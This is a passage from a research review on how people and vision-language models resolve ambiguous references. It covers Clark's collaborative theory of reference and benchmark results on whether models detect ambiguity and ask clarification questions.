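If listeners help shape a reference, people who hear the same words but can't respond should understand them less well. Michael Schober and Clark compared the two groups in 1989, and overhearers made more errors than addressees, as Clark and Krych (2004) summarize in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*. An overhearer can't say "uh" when "the rabbit" means nothing to them, and the speaker moves on once the addressee is satisfied.

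Clark and Krych then measured how much it matters whether the speaker can hear the listener and see what they are doing. A director had a model made of six to eight large Lego blocks and told a builder, who couldn't see it, how to make a copy. Each pair built ten models. For 14 pairs, the director could see the builder's hands and blocks. For another 14, a low barrier hid them, but the two could still talk. Ten more directors recorded their instructions on tape, and ten builders worked from the tapes later.

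| | Blocks visible | Blocks hidden | Taped instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average building time per model | 90 seconds | 194 seconds | 245 seconds |
| Words per model, both partners | 213 | 450 | not given |
| Models with an error | 4% | 5% | 39% |

Hiding the blocks more than doubled the time but hardly affected accuracy, because the partners made up for it by talking. They couldn't do this with the tapes. The builders could pause and rewind freely, so poor memory or hearing doesn't explain the errors. The instructions seem to have caused many of them. One director's builder got all ten models wrong, and a second builder given the same tape got nine wrong.

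Pairs in the visible condition saved time partly because builders could ask questions without speaking. Once builders thought they knew where a block went, they held it just above the spot and waited. Directors took this to mean "here?" and answered at once. In one exchange, a builder, Tess, held a block over four places one after another, and the director, Susan, rejected the first three and accepted the last, all within about four seconds. Builders usually began these movements about half a second before the director finished describing the place.

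Builders could also learn from the timing of a director's answer. Directors generally answered within a second, and Clark and Krych argue that a builder who got no answer in that time could conclude that the place was wrong. A robot could similarly ask "this one?" by stopping with its hand above a mug. But a user looking at their phone will not answer, and the robot should not infer anything from that silence.

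Whether the partners could see each other's faces made no measurable difference. People do look at faces, and one director shook her head at a builder as soon as he glanced up, but in a task like this one the useful evidence was what happened on the table. This is mildly encouraging for assistants without faces, provided that the user can see what they are doing.

### What the listener owes the speaker

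The literary model requires only that the listener guess the right referent. The collaborative account also requires the speaker to find out that the guess was right, or at least have a reason to think so. This follows from the grounding criterion, which Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, apply to every utterance.

Suppose the robot silently picks the blue mug, which happens to be the one the person wants, and takes it to another room to wash. The person doesn't know which mug it took, so they may follow it to check or ask for the mug again. If the robot says "the blue one" as it leaves, its guess is no more likely to be right, but the person can accept or correct it.

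A bare "okay" gives much weaker evidence, and people don't always use it honestly. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener who rejects a phrase suggests that the speaker chose it badly or that she herself is slow to understand, and she makes more work for both of them. So she may pretend to understand and hope that the rest of the conversation will fill in the gap. This is often harmless in gossip, where nobody has to act on the reference, but it is risky when the listener is about to pick something up.

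### Do speakers really keep track of their partners?

Some psychologists doubt that people keep a record of what their partner knows. One view is that partners come to use the same words through priming, which makes a word that someone has just said or heard easier to produce again. Another view attributes the same effects to ordinary memory. In either case, two people could settle on "the ice skater" without such a record. Some experiments also suggest that listeners first interpret an utterance from their own point of view, and that speakers choose certain sentence structures because they are easier to produce.

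Both sides have to explain cases like one in Horton and Gerrig (2005), where a speaker described a picture of a bird to one person as "the black bird with uh spots of white" and to another as "the firecracker bird". A supporter of conceptual pacts would say that the speaker had an agreement with the second person and knew that the first wasn't part of it. But seeing the second person may simply have reminded the speaker of the phrase.

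Simple priming doesn't easily explain several of the results. A director who has just been saying "the ice skater" goes back to a longer description when a new matcher sits down, even though the short one is just as fresh in mind. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite a 1966 experiment in which people who repeated their descriptions into a tape recorder shortened them less than people with a live partner did, though both had the same amount of practice. The memory account better explains the effect of changing partners, since a new face would remind the director of fewer of the old phrases. The evidence on names probably isn't enough by itself to rule that account out.

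Both views have more trouble explaining the Lego recordings. A director called Jane was telling Ken to put a block on the right-hand half of a green rectangle when he held it over the correct place. She broke off within about a third of a second, said "yes", and then finished with "of the green rectangle". Neither priming nor memory of earlier phrases explains why she stopped there. She didn't need an elaborate theory of Ken's beliefs either, because she could see where he was holding the block.

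## Finding the possible referents

A robot could copy Ken and hold its gripper over a mug until the user says yes, but only if it has detected that the user could mean more than one mug. To do that, it has to list the things the expression could refer to, use the conversation to rule some out, and check whether more than one is left. Most visual grounding software can't do the last step because its designers built it to give a single answer.

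### Why a single box hides the ambiguity

Visual grounding benchmarks usually pair each expression with one correct object. The model draws a box, and the scorer divides the area where it overlaps the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. A result of 0.5 or more normally counts as correct. If someone gives such a model "take that mug" and a picture of two mugs, it returns a box around one of them, just as it would if there were only one. If it picks the wrong mug, the scorer records a failure to locate the object, even though nobody could tell from the words and the picture which mug was meant.

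Inadumi and colleagues measured how much guessing this can conceal. Each of their dialogues starts with a request that could refer to several objects, and most end with only one possible object. Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model, found the right object 34% of the time from the first request alone, and 79% of the time when it also had the later turns needed to identify the object. Its guesses took the same form as its well-founded answers.

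In candidate-set visual grounding, the model has to box every object the reference could mean, instead of a single object. If it draws two boxes, the assistant can tell that the reference is ambiguous and which two objects to ask about. The benchmark for this task, CandVG, has 4,833 test items, made by cutting off 1,249 dialogues after each turn. In 2,284 of the items, more than one object is still possible.

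Where several objects remain, the scorer calculates precision (the share of the model's boxes that are right) and recall (the share of the possible objects that the model boxed). A selection of the 18 models they tested shows the usual pattern:

| Model | Target found when one object remains | Precision when several remain | Recall when several remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 62% | 62% | 54% |
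| Qwen3.5 27B | 82% | 84% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74% | 79% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78% | 82% | 60% |

The model that was best at finding a single target left out two-thirds of the possible targets, although its instructions asked for all of them. Its F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high, shows how close it came to just picking one object. When *k* objects are possible, a model that returns one correct box and nothing else gets an F1 of 2/(*k* + 1).

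| Objects still possible | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct box only | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 or less |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Qwen3.5 27B scored about as well as it would have by boxing one correct object every time. GPT-5.6 Terra did much better in crowded scenes. F1 is not very informative in the two-mug case, though, because always picking one of the two mugs would score 0.67, more than any of the 18 models scored there.

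The list of candidates should also shrink as the conversation goes on. Qwen3.5 27B started with too few candidates, so a robot relying on it would often fail to detect the ambiguity. Qwen3-VL 4B started with about the right number but didn't remove enough of them. When the dialogue had settled on one object, it still returned two or more boxes 74% of the time, which could lead a robot to keep asking questions the user had already answered. GPT-5.6 Luna listed too few objects in the first two turns and slightly too many in the third.

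### Ambiguity in the words and in the scene

Every CandVG dialogue opens with an ambiguous request, so the benchmark can't test whether a model can tell ambiguous requests from clear ones. JAG-D, the source of the two-mug example, does test this. Cecchinato and colleagues assembled 480 items, each with a picture from a robot's viewpoint, an instruction in Japanese and the short conversation before it. AI models drafted the text, and two native speakers checked and corrected it. The instruction is ambiguous in 232 items, which are split about evenly among the four types.

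The models first had to label each instruction as ambiguous or not from the picture and the instruction alone. In a separate test they had to locate the target, with and without the conversation. These are the results for Qwen3-VL, in a version with 8 billion parameters:

| Source of the ambiguity | Labelled ambiguous | Target located from the instruction alone | Target located with the conversation |
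|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects of the same kind | 33% | 55% | 62% |
| Several objects with the same attribute | 55% | 53% | 67% |
| Pronoun | 97% | 21% | 64% |
| Omitted object | 100% | 24% | 84% |

Qwen3-VL also labelled 94% of the clear instructions correctly, so it wasn't labelling everything as ambiguous, as two of the Japanese models nearly did. Google's Gemma 3 showed a similar split, scoring 40% and 53% on ambiguity in the scene and 97% and 93% on ambiguity in the words.

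The high figures for pronouns and omitted objects are less impressive than they look. Without the earlier conversation, "put it on the table" is ambiguous in almost any room, so a program that only checked the text for pronouns and missing objects could probably do well on those items without the image. "Pass me the mug", however, is ambiguous only if the room has more than one mug, which the model can determine only from the image.

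The low figures in the table also depend on the prompt, which was in English and included a few worked examples. Without the examples, Qwen3-VL caught only 7% of the cases with several objects of the same kind. With a Japanese prompt and no examples, it caught 57% but also labelled 17% of the clear instructions ambiguous. Some of the weakness therefore comes from a bias against using the label. The prompt may have encouraged this bias by defining an ambiguous instruction as one whose object is "not clearly identifiable in the image", since two mugs in plain view are both clearly identifiable as mugs.

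The conversation helped most when it supplied a missing word. The gain was 60 percentage points for omitted objects and 43 for pronouns, but only 7 for several objects of the same kind. This last group also had less room to improve, because a guess between two mugs is right about half the time, while *totte* ("pass") could mean anything on the table. For 58 of the 232 ambiguous instructions, Cecchinato and colleagues deliberately wrote a conversation that doesn't resolve the ambiguity. In one, the robot mentions two white mugs, and the person agrees that they look alike and then asks for "the mug". A human listener would ask which one, but the scoring still required a box around a particular mug.

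To find out what in the conversation was helping, they altered it and gave Qwen3-VL the ambiguous instructions again:

| What the model received with the instruction | Target located |
|---|---|
| The full conversation | 69% |
| The robot's turns only | 66% |
| All turns, shuffled | 65% |
| The last two turns | 63% |
| All turns, in reverse order | 61% |
| The person's turns only | 61% |
| The first two turns | 49% |
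| An unrelated conversation of the same length | 38% |
| Nothing | 38% |

An unrelated conversation was no better than none, so the gain came from the content. The order hardly mattered, which suggests that the model was mostly using descriptive words, such as "dark blue" or "next to the tissue box", wherever they occurred. In the published examples, the robot does much of the describing and the person often just confirms, which would explain why the robot's turns were enough. A harder test would be a conversation in which the person rejects one description and accepts another, because the model would have to track which one they had agreed on.

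Older visual grounding models can't process a conversation and need a short phrase as input. When Cecchinato and colleagues had GPT-5.2 condense the conversation into a description of the target, the accuracy of two such models roughly doubled, from 27% to 53% and from 25% to 54%.

### Rewriting "it" before looking for it

In *MM-Conv*, Deichler, O'Regan and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea on spontaneous speech. They recorded 6.7 hours of pairs talking about virtual apartments, with one person playing a role such as a landlord or the proud owner of a new flat. They marked 4,211 references by the main speaker, about half of them pronouns.

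Given the picture and the recent conversation, the best of five vision-language models located a pronoun's referent 30% of the time. People given the same kind of material clicked on the right object 55% of the time, but their test was more lenient because a click only had to land inside the correct box.

Deichler and colleagues then split the task into two steps. A language model without access to the image rewrote the reference as an explicit phrase, such as "the wall painting" for "it", and a visual model searched the image for the object described. When Qwen2.5-VL did both steps, its success rate rose from 30% to 50% on pronouns and from 30% to 41% on partial descriptions such as "the yellowish one", but barely changed on full descriptions. GroundingDINO, an object detector that can't use conversation, reached 57% on the rewritten pronouns.

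The visual model found the target 55.0% of the time after a good rewrite, 32.5% after a borderline one and 23.4% after a bad one. When the new phrase named the wrong object, the model found the target 7.5% of the time.

Deichler and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is doing the linguistic and visual reasoning in one step, not visual grounding itself. The gains support the first claim, but 45% of the good rewrites still ended in failure, so even well-described objects were often hard to find in these scenes. The rewriter also received a list of the visible objects, which a robot in a real kitchen would have to compile itself. The CandVG results show how incomplete that list might be.

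Rewriting can also hide ambiguity, as a single box does. The prompt required the rewriter to produce one unambiguous phrase, and to choose the closest match if nothing fitted exactly. If the conversation could refer to either of two paintings, the visual model receives a description of only one, with no sign that the other was possible. To notice such cases, an assistant would have to let the rewriter return two phrases.

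### Signals that a choice remains

Asking a model outright whether a request is ambiguous gave mixed results on JAG-D. Researchers have also tried to infer it from how the model responds, or from what happens inside it. Three of these signals work as follows:

| Signal | Input | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated samples | The same picture and request, several times, with some randomness in the answers | Group the answers that mean the same thing and measure how evenly they are spread | An uncertainty score |
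| Entropy over candidates | A list of possible objects with a score for each | Rescale the scores to add up to 1 and calculate their entropy | An uncertainty score, plus the list of rival objects |
| Text-to-image attention | The weights inside the model that link each word to each patch of the picture | Average them into one map and pass it to a small trained network | A probability that the request is ambiguous, plus a map of where |

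Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the options. For probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, it is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Two equally likely mugs give 1 bit, a split of 90% to 10% gives about 0.47, and a single certain mug gives 0.

When a model is sampled repeatedly, the probability of each referent is its share of the answers. If the model picks the left mug six times out of ten and the right one four times, the entropy is 0.97 bits, a strong sign of ambiguity. But if the model is so biased toward the left mug that it picks it all ten times, the entropy is 0. Answers can therefore agree for reasons unrelated to what the user meant.

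*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this signal on photos and questions from blind people. In one group of questions, either a reference was ambiguous or the photo lacked the necessary evidence. A question from this group got a higher uncertainty score than a clear one 80% of the time with Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 75% of the time with Gemini 3.8 Flash, where chance is 50%. Both models did better, at 89% and 83%, when the question was badly worded. The paper also found that some apparently good detectors may actually be responding to answer length.

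Sampling works even with closed models because it needs only their answers. But it takes time, and a person waiting for a mug might notice the delay. *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes in grounded vision-language models* (2026) points out that a similar method for boxes, which measures the spread of the sampled coordinates, needs several samples for every item.

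Scoring a list of candidates can be quicker. In the pointing system by Lu and colleagues, a VLM gives each possible object a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system combines this score with how well the object fits the direction of the user's hand, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose both mugs get the same score from the VLM, but the hand fits the left one three times as well. Their probabilities are then 75% and 25%, and the entropy is 0.81 bits. Lu and colleagues narrow the list by keeping the smallest group of objects whose probabilities add up to at least 90%, rather than by using entropy. Here, that group includes both mugs. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) describes a similar method, KnowNo, which keeps a set of possible actions and has the robot ask for help if more than one remains.

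This signal is reliable only if the list is complete and the scores are accurate. If the VLM misses the second mug, the first gets a probability of 100% and the entropy is 0, and the recall figures from CandVG suggest that this will happen often. Rescaling also hides cases where nothing fits, because a lone bowl with a score of 0.1 ends up at 100% too. Lu and colleagues did not calibrate the confidence scores, because that would take a huge dataset, and they show an example in which the VLM's scores were biased.

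A consistency check can catch some incomplete lists. *Towards Open-World Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) has the model count the objects that match an expression and, separately, draw boxes around them. If it counts two mugs but boxes only one, it has to look again. The check can't help if the model makes the same mistake both times.

In *CLUE*, Abrini and Chetouani (2026) look for ambiguity inside the model instead. When a VLM processes "the apple", attention weights determine how much each word draws on each patch of the picture. In a scene with two apples, they found that "detect the apple" produced two peaks of attention, one over each apple, while "detect the red apple" produced one. They took the weights from a layer about halfway through a 3-billion-parameter model, averaged them into a map of 32 by 32 patches, and trained a small network to predict from the map whether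 the instruction was ambiguous. Most of the roughly 4,000 training examples came from simulated or staged tabletop scenes.

The detector had an F1 of 0.85 on similar scenes and 0.77 on real photos. On the photos it caught 87% of the ambiguous instructions, but about a third of the instructions it flagged were not ambiguous. A version that learned to answer yes or no in words did better, with 0.91 and 0.84, but its attention maps became too noisy to interpret. The map is the detector's most useful feature for a robot, because it could show which two apples to ask about. The detector learned about duplicate objects from the simulated scenes, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it would handle pronouns or objects that share only a colour. It also needs access to the model's internal weights, which companies with closed models don't usually give.

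These studies used different models and different requests, so their scores can't show which signal is best.

### Does the model miss the second mug or ignore it?

Cecchinato and colleagues think models handle visual ambiguity poorly because they react to surface cues in the wording, such as a pronoun, and don't reason about what is in the scene. Another possibility is that the models don't perceive all the objects. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, because a sharper camera or a better image encoder won't help a model that already perceives them all.

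Perception is part of the problem on CandVG. When Inadumi and colleagues gave the models the coordinates of the true candidates, the F1 of one small model, InternVL3.5 4B, rose from 0.36 to 0.79. But the F1 of Qwen3.5 27B rose only from 0.44 to 0.60, and it still returned just 49% of the right objects. It can't have missed the rest because it failed to locate them, since their positions were in its input. Without the coordinates, a prompt to list every plausible object and then remove those the dialogue contradicted raised its recall from 33% to about 41%. The same prompt did not improve the recall of two of the three 4B models.

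Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations directly in *Seeing is not Enough*. They asked five VLMs questions such as "What color is the car?" about pictures with several cars. By default, the models gave a single answer at least 95% of the time. Many responses listed the different cars and their colours but still settled on one. For four of the five models, marking the objects made little difference, and they handled at most 10% of the ambiguous questions properly. Keeping the marks and adding a procedure of inspecting, judging and then deciding raised this to between 87% and 91%, with almost no errors on questions that had only one possible referent.

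Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, reaching 76% with the marks alone. Some of the other models' improvement may also have come from permission to give several answers or ask a question, since an ordinary question about a car doesn't suggest that either is allowed.

In *AmbiSteer*, Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Qwen3-VL 8B, the model that missed two-thirds of the same-kind cases on JAG-D. The classifier distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 77% accuracy on one dataset and 94% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet on the first dataset the model almost never asked for clarification unless told to. The information was available in the model but had little effect on its answers. However, the activations also encode the wording of the question, so the classifier may have picked up on phrases that the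 ambiguous questions had in common.

The JAG-D results support the same conclusion, because changing only the prompt greatly affected how many same-kind cases Qwen3-VL detected. The double peaks that Abrini and Chetouani found over the two apples existed before they trained the model to detect ambiguity.

So when two mugs are in plain view, it's more likely that the model detects both but doesn't check whether the request distinguishes them. Perception probably matters more in crowded scenes and for small models. Asking Qwen3-VL to box every mug in the JAG-D pictures would help test this explanation. If it boxed both mugs in the scenes where it had called "pass me the mug" unambiguous, a failure to detect the mugs would be a very unlikely cause.

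## Whether models ask when a reference is unclear

Even a model that detects both mugs may not ask which one the person means. How often models ask depends a good deal on the test setup. Researchers can give a model an ambiguous question without mentioning asking to learn what it does by default, or tell it that it may ask to learn whether it can pick the right moments. Records of real conversations show how people word their requests, but usually nobody can check what they meant.

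### When nobody mentions asking

Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2025), in *RACQUET*, wrote 500 questions about photographs of everyday scenes, such as "What color is the bus?" for a picture with three buses. Each question asks about one thing, but the picture contains several things of that kind. The researchers avoided questions where one candidate clearly stood out, so a listener would have little reason to prefer any of them. They sorted the responses into three classes:

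- An explicit response asks which bus the person means or gives the colours of several buses.
- An implicit response picks one bus but identifies it, as in "The bus in the middle is blue".
- A high-risk response picks one without identifying it, as in "The bus is red".

Four people answered a sample of 25 questions, and 91% of their responses explicitly acknowledged the ambiguity, about half by asking a question and half by describing several referents. The researchers also tested eight models, counting two releases of GPT-4o separately. GPT-4o explicitly acknowledged the ambiguity most often, in 43% of its responses, while the LLaVA models and Qwen-VL-Chat gave high-risk responses more than 79% of the time. When the models acknowledged the ambiguity, they always described several referents and never asked a question.

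When someone asks what colour the bus is and there are several, listing the colour of each bus often works as well as asking which one they mean, because the person gets the answer without having to say anything more. But a robot can't respond to "take that mug" with a list, so GPT-4o would probably do worse than its 43% on requests for action.

Implicit responses are also more useful than they may seem, because they help users notice a misunderstanding. Someone who is told that "the bus in the middle" is blue can object that they meant another one, which is a third-position repair. An answer like "The bus is red" doesn't show which bus it describes. This matters particularly to blind users, who, as Testoni and colleagues point out, may not know that their question is ambiguous.

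When GPT-4o, LLaVA-34B and Molmo 7B-D picked a single object, it was the largest or the most central one in 76% to 78% of cases, compared with about half for a random pick. The people who saw these pictures mostly didn't rely on the centre, although it is a reasonable place to look for a photograph's subject. In a companion set of pictures designed to test for social bias, the models' guesses mostly followed stereotypes.

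Testoni and colleagues then told the same three models to reason step by step before giving a final answer. GPT-4o mentioned several possible referents at some point in 69% of its responses. Yet none of the models acknowledged the ambiguity in more than about 16% of its final answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4o without the instruction. The wording may partly explain this, since a request for "the final answer" implies that there is only one.

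### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Dai and colleagues ran the closest thing to a repeat, also asking models about photographs with several possible referents. Many of the photographs came from the same collection. In one condition, they told the models to list the visible candidates before answering. The table shows how often each model left the choice open, either by covering the different referents or by asking which one was meant.

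| Model | No instruction | Told to list candidates first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 4% | 45% |
| GLM-4.6V | 0% | 37% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 89% |

These figures don't show that newer models are worse than GPT-4o, because the questions and scoring were different. Changing the pictures alone can also change the result substantially. Without any instruction, Gemini 3.1 Pro left the choice open 3% of the time on the first set of photographs and 20% on a second set. Even so, GPT-4o's step-by-step responses showed the same gap that Dai and colleagues found between listing the candidates and acting on the list.

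Models behave similarly when there is no picture. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that language models often recognized a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered directly when asked the question itself. Supplying retrieved documents helped the models answer but made them even less likely to ask. A picture may have a similar effect, since it always gives the model something to report, such as the colour of a bus.

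### "Why can it fly?"

Text-only conversations also make it easier to control which referents are possible. In *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025), one conversation mentions a helicopter and a drum, and then the user asks, "Why can it fly?" Common sense is enough to identify the referent, because drums don't fly. If the conversation also mentions an owl, "it" could mean the helicopter or the owl. Ellinger and Groh made 52 clear conversations and 227 ambiguous ones, and tested five models on them in five languages.

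The models scored above 90% on the clear questions. On the ambiguous ones, they committed to an answer 78% of the time on average. GPT-4o hedged in 35% of its responses, with phrases such as "if you meant...", and asked for clarification in about 5%. Qwen3-32B hedged in 41% and asked in 8%. Several other models almost never did either.

Adding an instruction to respond in simple language nearly eliminated both, even though the instruction concerned only the style of the answer. The models then committed to an answer 97% of the time, and GPT-4o's rate of clarification requests fell to about 0.1%. Some people who need simple language, such as children, learners and people with cognitive impairments, may find it harder to notice that the assistant has answered about the wrong thing.

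Ellinger and Groh suspect that the models' training discourages questions. To see whether training could also encourage them, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer good responses over bad ones, using 1,388 pairs that were all about flying. On ambiguous questions about other properties, its score rose from 13% to 96%, and asking for clarification became its most common response.

The scoring rules make the 96% less impressive. A clarification request always counted as correct, while a committed answer had to mention both possible referents. Every question in the test was ambiguous, so a model that replied "what do you mean?" to everything would have scored 100%. The result shows that a small amount of training can change the habit, but not whether the model learned when to ask.

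### Questions about a home

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests embodied agents that answer questions about a home, either from a first-person video or by exploring it. Before the tests, 50 people watched such videos and wrote 500 questions for a robot, and 32% of the questions left out something the robot would need to know. That figure covers every kind of missing information, so it doesn't measure how often references alone are unclear.

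The AbstainEQA benchmark pairs 1,636 questions that an agent should decline to answer with 1,636 that it can answer. The questions it should decline fall into five types. One type has an ambiguous reference, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" in a home with several white cabinets. Another asks for information that the video doesn't contain, such as who put a vase on the table. The results table shows how often people and models correctly declined.

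| | Ambiguous reference | Information not in the video | All five types |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89% | 99% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 86% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 73% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 11% | 83% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 52% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 3% | 1% |

Most of these models could decline to answer. They did so fairly often when information was missing, but hardly ever when the reference was ambiguous. This is probably because nothing seems to be missing when a reference is ambiguous. The video shows a white cabinet with something on it, and an answer about that cabinet would look adequate.

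But declining to answer isn't the same as repair. An agent that describes what is on each of two white cabinets helps the user without declining to answer. An agent that says only "I can't answer that" tells the user about as little as "huh?" does. The scores for ambiguous references therefore don't directly show how often these models would ask "which cabinet?"

The wording of the questions also makes it possible to guess which ones to decline. When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B on both kinds of question, it correctly declined 83% of the time. A version trained without the videos did so 86% of the time, and a simple classifier based only on which words occurred reached 85%. Training on such data could teach a robot to decline questions containing certain phrases without checking how many cabinets there are.

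An unclear question can also make an agent search longer when it has to explore a home. With unclear questions, one exploring agent reached its target in 61% of cases, compared with 77% for clear ones, and it processed an average of 51 video frames instead of 36. The researchers give the example of a robot that wanders around a house because the user didn't specify which pillow to check.

### When the instructions allow a question

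To encourage models to ask, Testoni and colleagues added "Let me know if you need further information to answer the question" to the prompt. This increased the share of explicit responses from GPT-4o and LLaVA-34B but reduced it for Molmo 7B-D. Nearly all the explicit responses still described several referents.

Stronger instructions to decline questions can also make models decline ones they could answer. When Wu and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-VL 7B to watch for questions it should decline, it declined 76% of them, up from 29%, but the share of its refusals that were justified fell from 77% to 57%. With a more detailed prompt, one exploring agent declined over 99% of the questions it should have declined, but also nearly all of those it could have answered.

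Testing whether models ask at the right moments requires a task in which researchers know the intended referent and can vary the difficulty. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of a game played by people. Both players see three grids of nine coloured squares. The speaker describes one grid, for example as "Middle square is dark purple", and the listener has to pick it out. The grids have clearly different colours in easy rounds and similar colours in hard rounds. Human listeners, who could reply to the speaker, chose correctly 92% of the time.

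Three models played the listener, with only the speaker's first description to guide them. They first had to choose a grid without asking questions. The researchers ran each round five times, took the most common choice as the answer and used the level of agreement to measure confidence. They then ran each round once more, telling the models to ask a clarification question when uncertain.

| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
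|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when it had to choose | 91% | 77% | 53% |
| Asked in easy rounds | 6% | 26% | 0% |
| Asked in medium rounds | 17% | 23% | 0% |
| Asked in hard rounds | 17% | 24% | 0% |
| Asked in all rounds | 13% | 24% | 0% |
| First choice correct in rounds where it later asked | 71% | 78% | – |

GPT-5-mini asked at better moments than the other models. It asked more often when the grids were similar, and its first choices had been less accurate in those rounds than in the rest. When it didn't ask, it was right 94% of the time. That accuracy is what one would expect from leaving out those less accurate rounds, so the instruction didn't make it better at telling the grids apart.

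Even so, in 71% of the rounds where GPT-5-mini asked, its first choice had been correct. Asking can still make sense in those rounds, since a listener can guess right without good reason to be sure. But each question would take some of the user's time, and most wouldn't change the outcome.

The 7B model had the most to gain from asking questions but never asked one in these rounds. It was wrong nearly half the time, but its five answers agreed with each other 88% of the time on average, so it was consistently wrong in many rounds. The 72B model asked about as often in easy rounds as in hard ones. On the much larger full dataset, its first choices were 63% accurate in the rounds where it asked, compared with 71% overall, so its questions weren't entirely random.

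### Whether the answers helped

Ali and colleagues then read all 116 questions that the 72B model asked in these rounds and judged only 42% of them relevant to the task. For example, they rejected a request to clarify which grid the speaker meant. They considered it too generic because it didn't identify what was unclear.

In the colour game, the speaker's whole job is to say which grid they mean. If the listener asks "which one?", the speaker learns only that the description failed. The question therefore works more like "huh?" in this game, although it is an ordinary restricted request between people.

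One of the researchers then played the speaker. She answered the relevant questions and replied to the rest by describing the grid again in clearer terms. For example, she replied to the question about which grid by saying it was the one with the darkest purple in the middle, and the model switched from the wrong grid to the right one.

Overall, though, the replies didn't help. The model chose correctly in 90 of the 116 rounds before asking and in 86 afterwards. It did slightly better in the hard rounds and worse in the others. Its confidence rose from 87% to 90%. With so few rounds, the drop in accuracy may be chance, but there is no sign of the improvement one would hope for from a cooperative human.

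Bad questions can't be the whole explanation, because the researcher gave a clearer description even when the question was poor. The model probably also had trouble matching descriptions to grids. A household robot with the same weakness could ask the right question about two mugs, hear "the one with the thinner handle" and still take the wrong one.

### In conversations with real users

The people who wrote these test questions knew the questions were ambiguous, whereas users usually think they have been clear. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of people using two text chatbots, one of them Bing Chat. They used GPT-4o-mini to label what each turn did, such as asking for clarification or correcting a misunderstanding, and checked a sample of the labels by hand.

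One study reports that models clarified a third as often as people did, in 2% of their turns compared with 6%. The people were the chatbots' own users, whose job in a conversation differs from an assistant's. The label also covered turns in which someone cleared up a misunderstanding without being asked. In another dataset, where a person played the assistant, the human assistants also clarified in 2% of their turns. The one-third figure therefore doesn't show that the models asked less often than a human assistant would. Because the tasks differed between the datasets, the matching 2% rates don't show that the models asked often enough, either.

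Users' later behavior is better evidence of a problem. In the chatbot logs, corrections and reworded requests made up about 23% of users' turns, compared with 7% when the assistant was human. People who used one of the chatbots repeatedly began about 11% of their sessions by correcting or rewording a request from the previous half hour.

In 45% of their turns, the models also gave much more information than the user had asked for, compared with 5% for human assistants. This resembles the lists in the picture tests. A long answer that covers several readings can save the user from having to answer a question, but the user then has to find the part that applies.

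Users who corrected or reworded a request tended to do so again. In one set of logs, 12% of users' first turns were corrections or reworded requests, but the chance that another would follow was 30%. On Bing Chat, the figures were 8% and 32%. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, but a difficult task or a demanding user could produce the same pattern, so the logs don't show that a well-timed question would have prevented the later ones.

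### The Rifts benchmark

Shaikh and colleagues used the logs to build a benchmark called Rifts. They trained a small language model to predict from a user's message, without the assistant's reply, whether the user would next have to correct or clarify something or ask for more. They then selected 1,740 opening messages for which the prediction was correct and especially confident, including some where the user was likely to do none of these things.

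A model passes an item if it responds as the prediction calls for. It should ask for clarification if the user would otherwise have to clarify or correct something, ask a follow-up question if the user would want to take the task further, and ask nothing if the message is clear. The tested models averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They passed 96% of the items that needed no question but only about 2% of those that called for one.

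To fix this, the researchers used a version of their predictor to decide when to tell the model to ask a clarification or follow-up question. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54%, about twice that of any model without it. The language model itself didn't change, so much of the improvement must come from adding the instruction at the right times.

But a predictor also determined which items needed a question. The researchers trained separate predictors on separate data to avoid leakage, but the two use the same method and probably make some of the same mistakes. The predictor also wasn't very accurate across the logs, scoring 0.61 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

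Some of the expected responses in Rifts are also debatable. "What causes tailbone pain?" counts as a message that needs clarification, though many people would be happy with a list of common causes. "I need to remove a heart" is a better example, because the user could be talking about surgery or a picture. Few of the published examples depend on which of several objects somebody meant, so a low score on Rifts is only indirect evidence of how a model would handle "take that mug".

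### Instructions from a puzzle partner

The closest study of real instructions about visible objects is *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026). It uses recordings of people telling an AI partner which puzzle pieces to place. The person could see the target pattern but not the partner's 24 pieces, so "the pink spiral piece" might seem clear to them even when the AI had two that matched.

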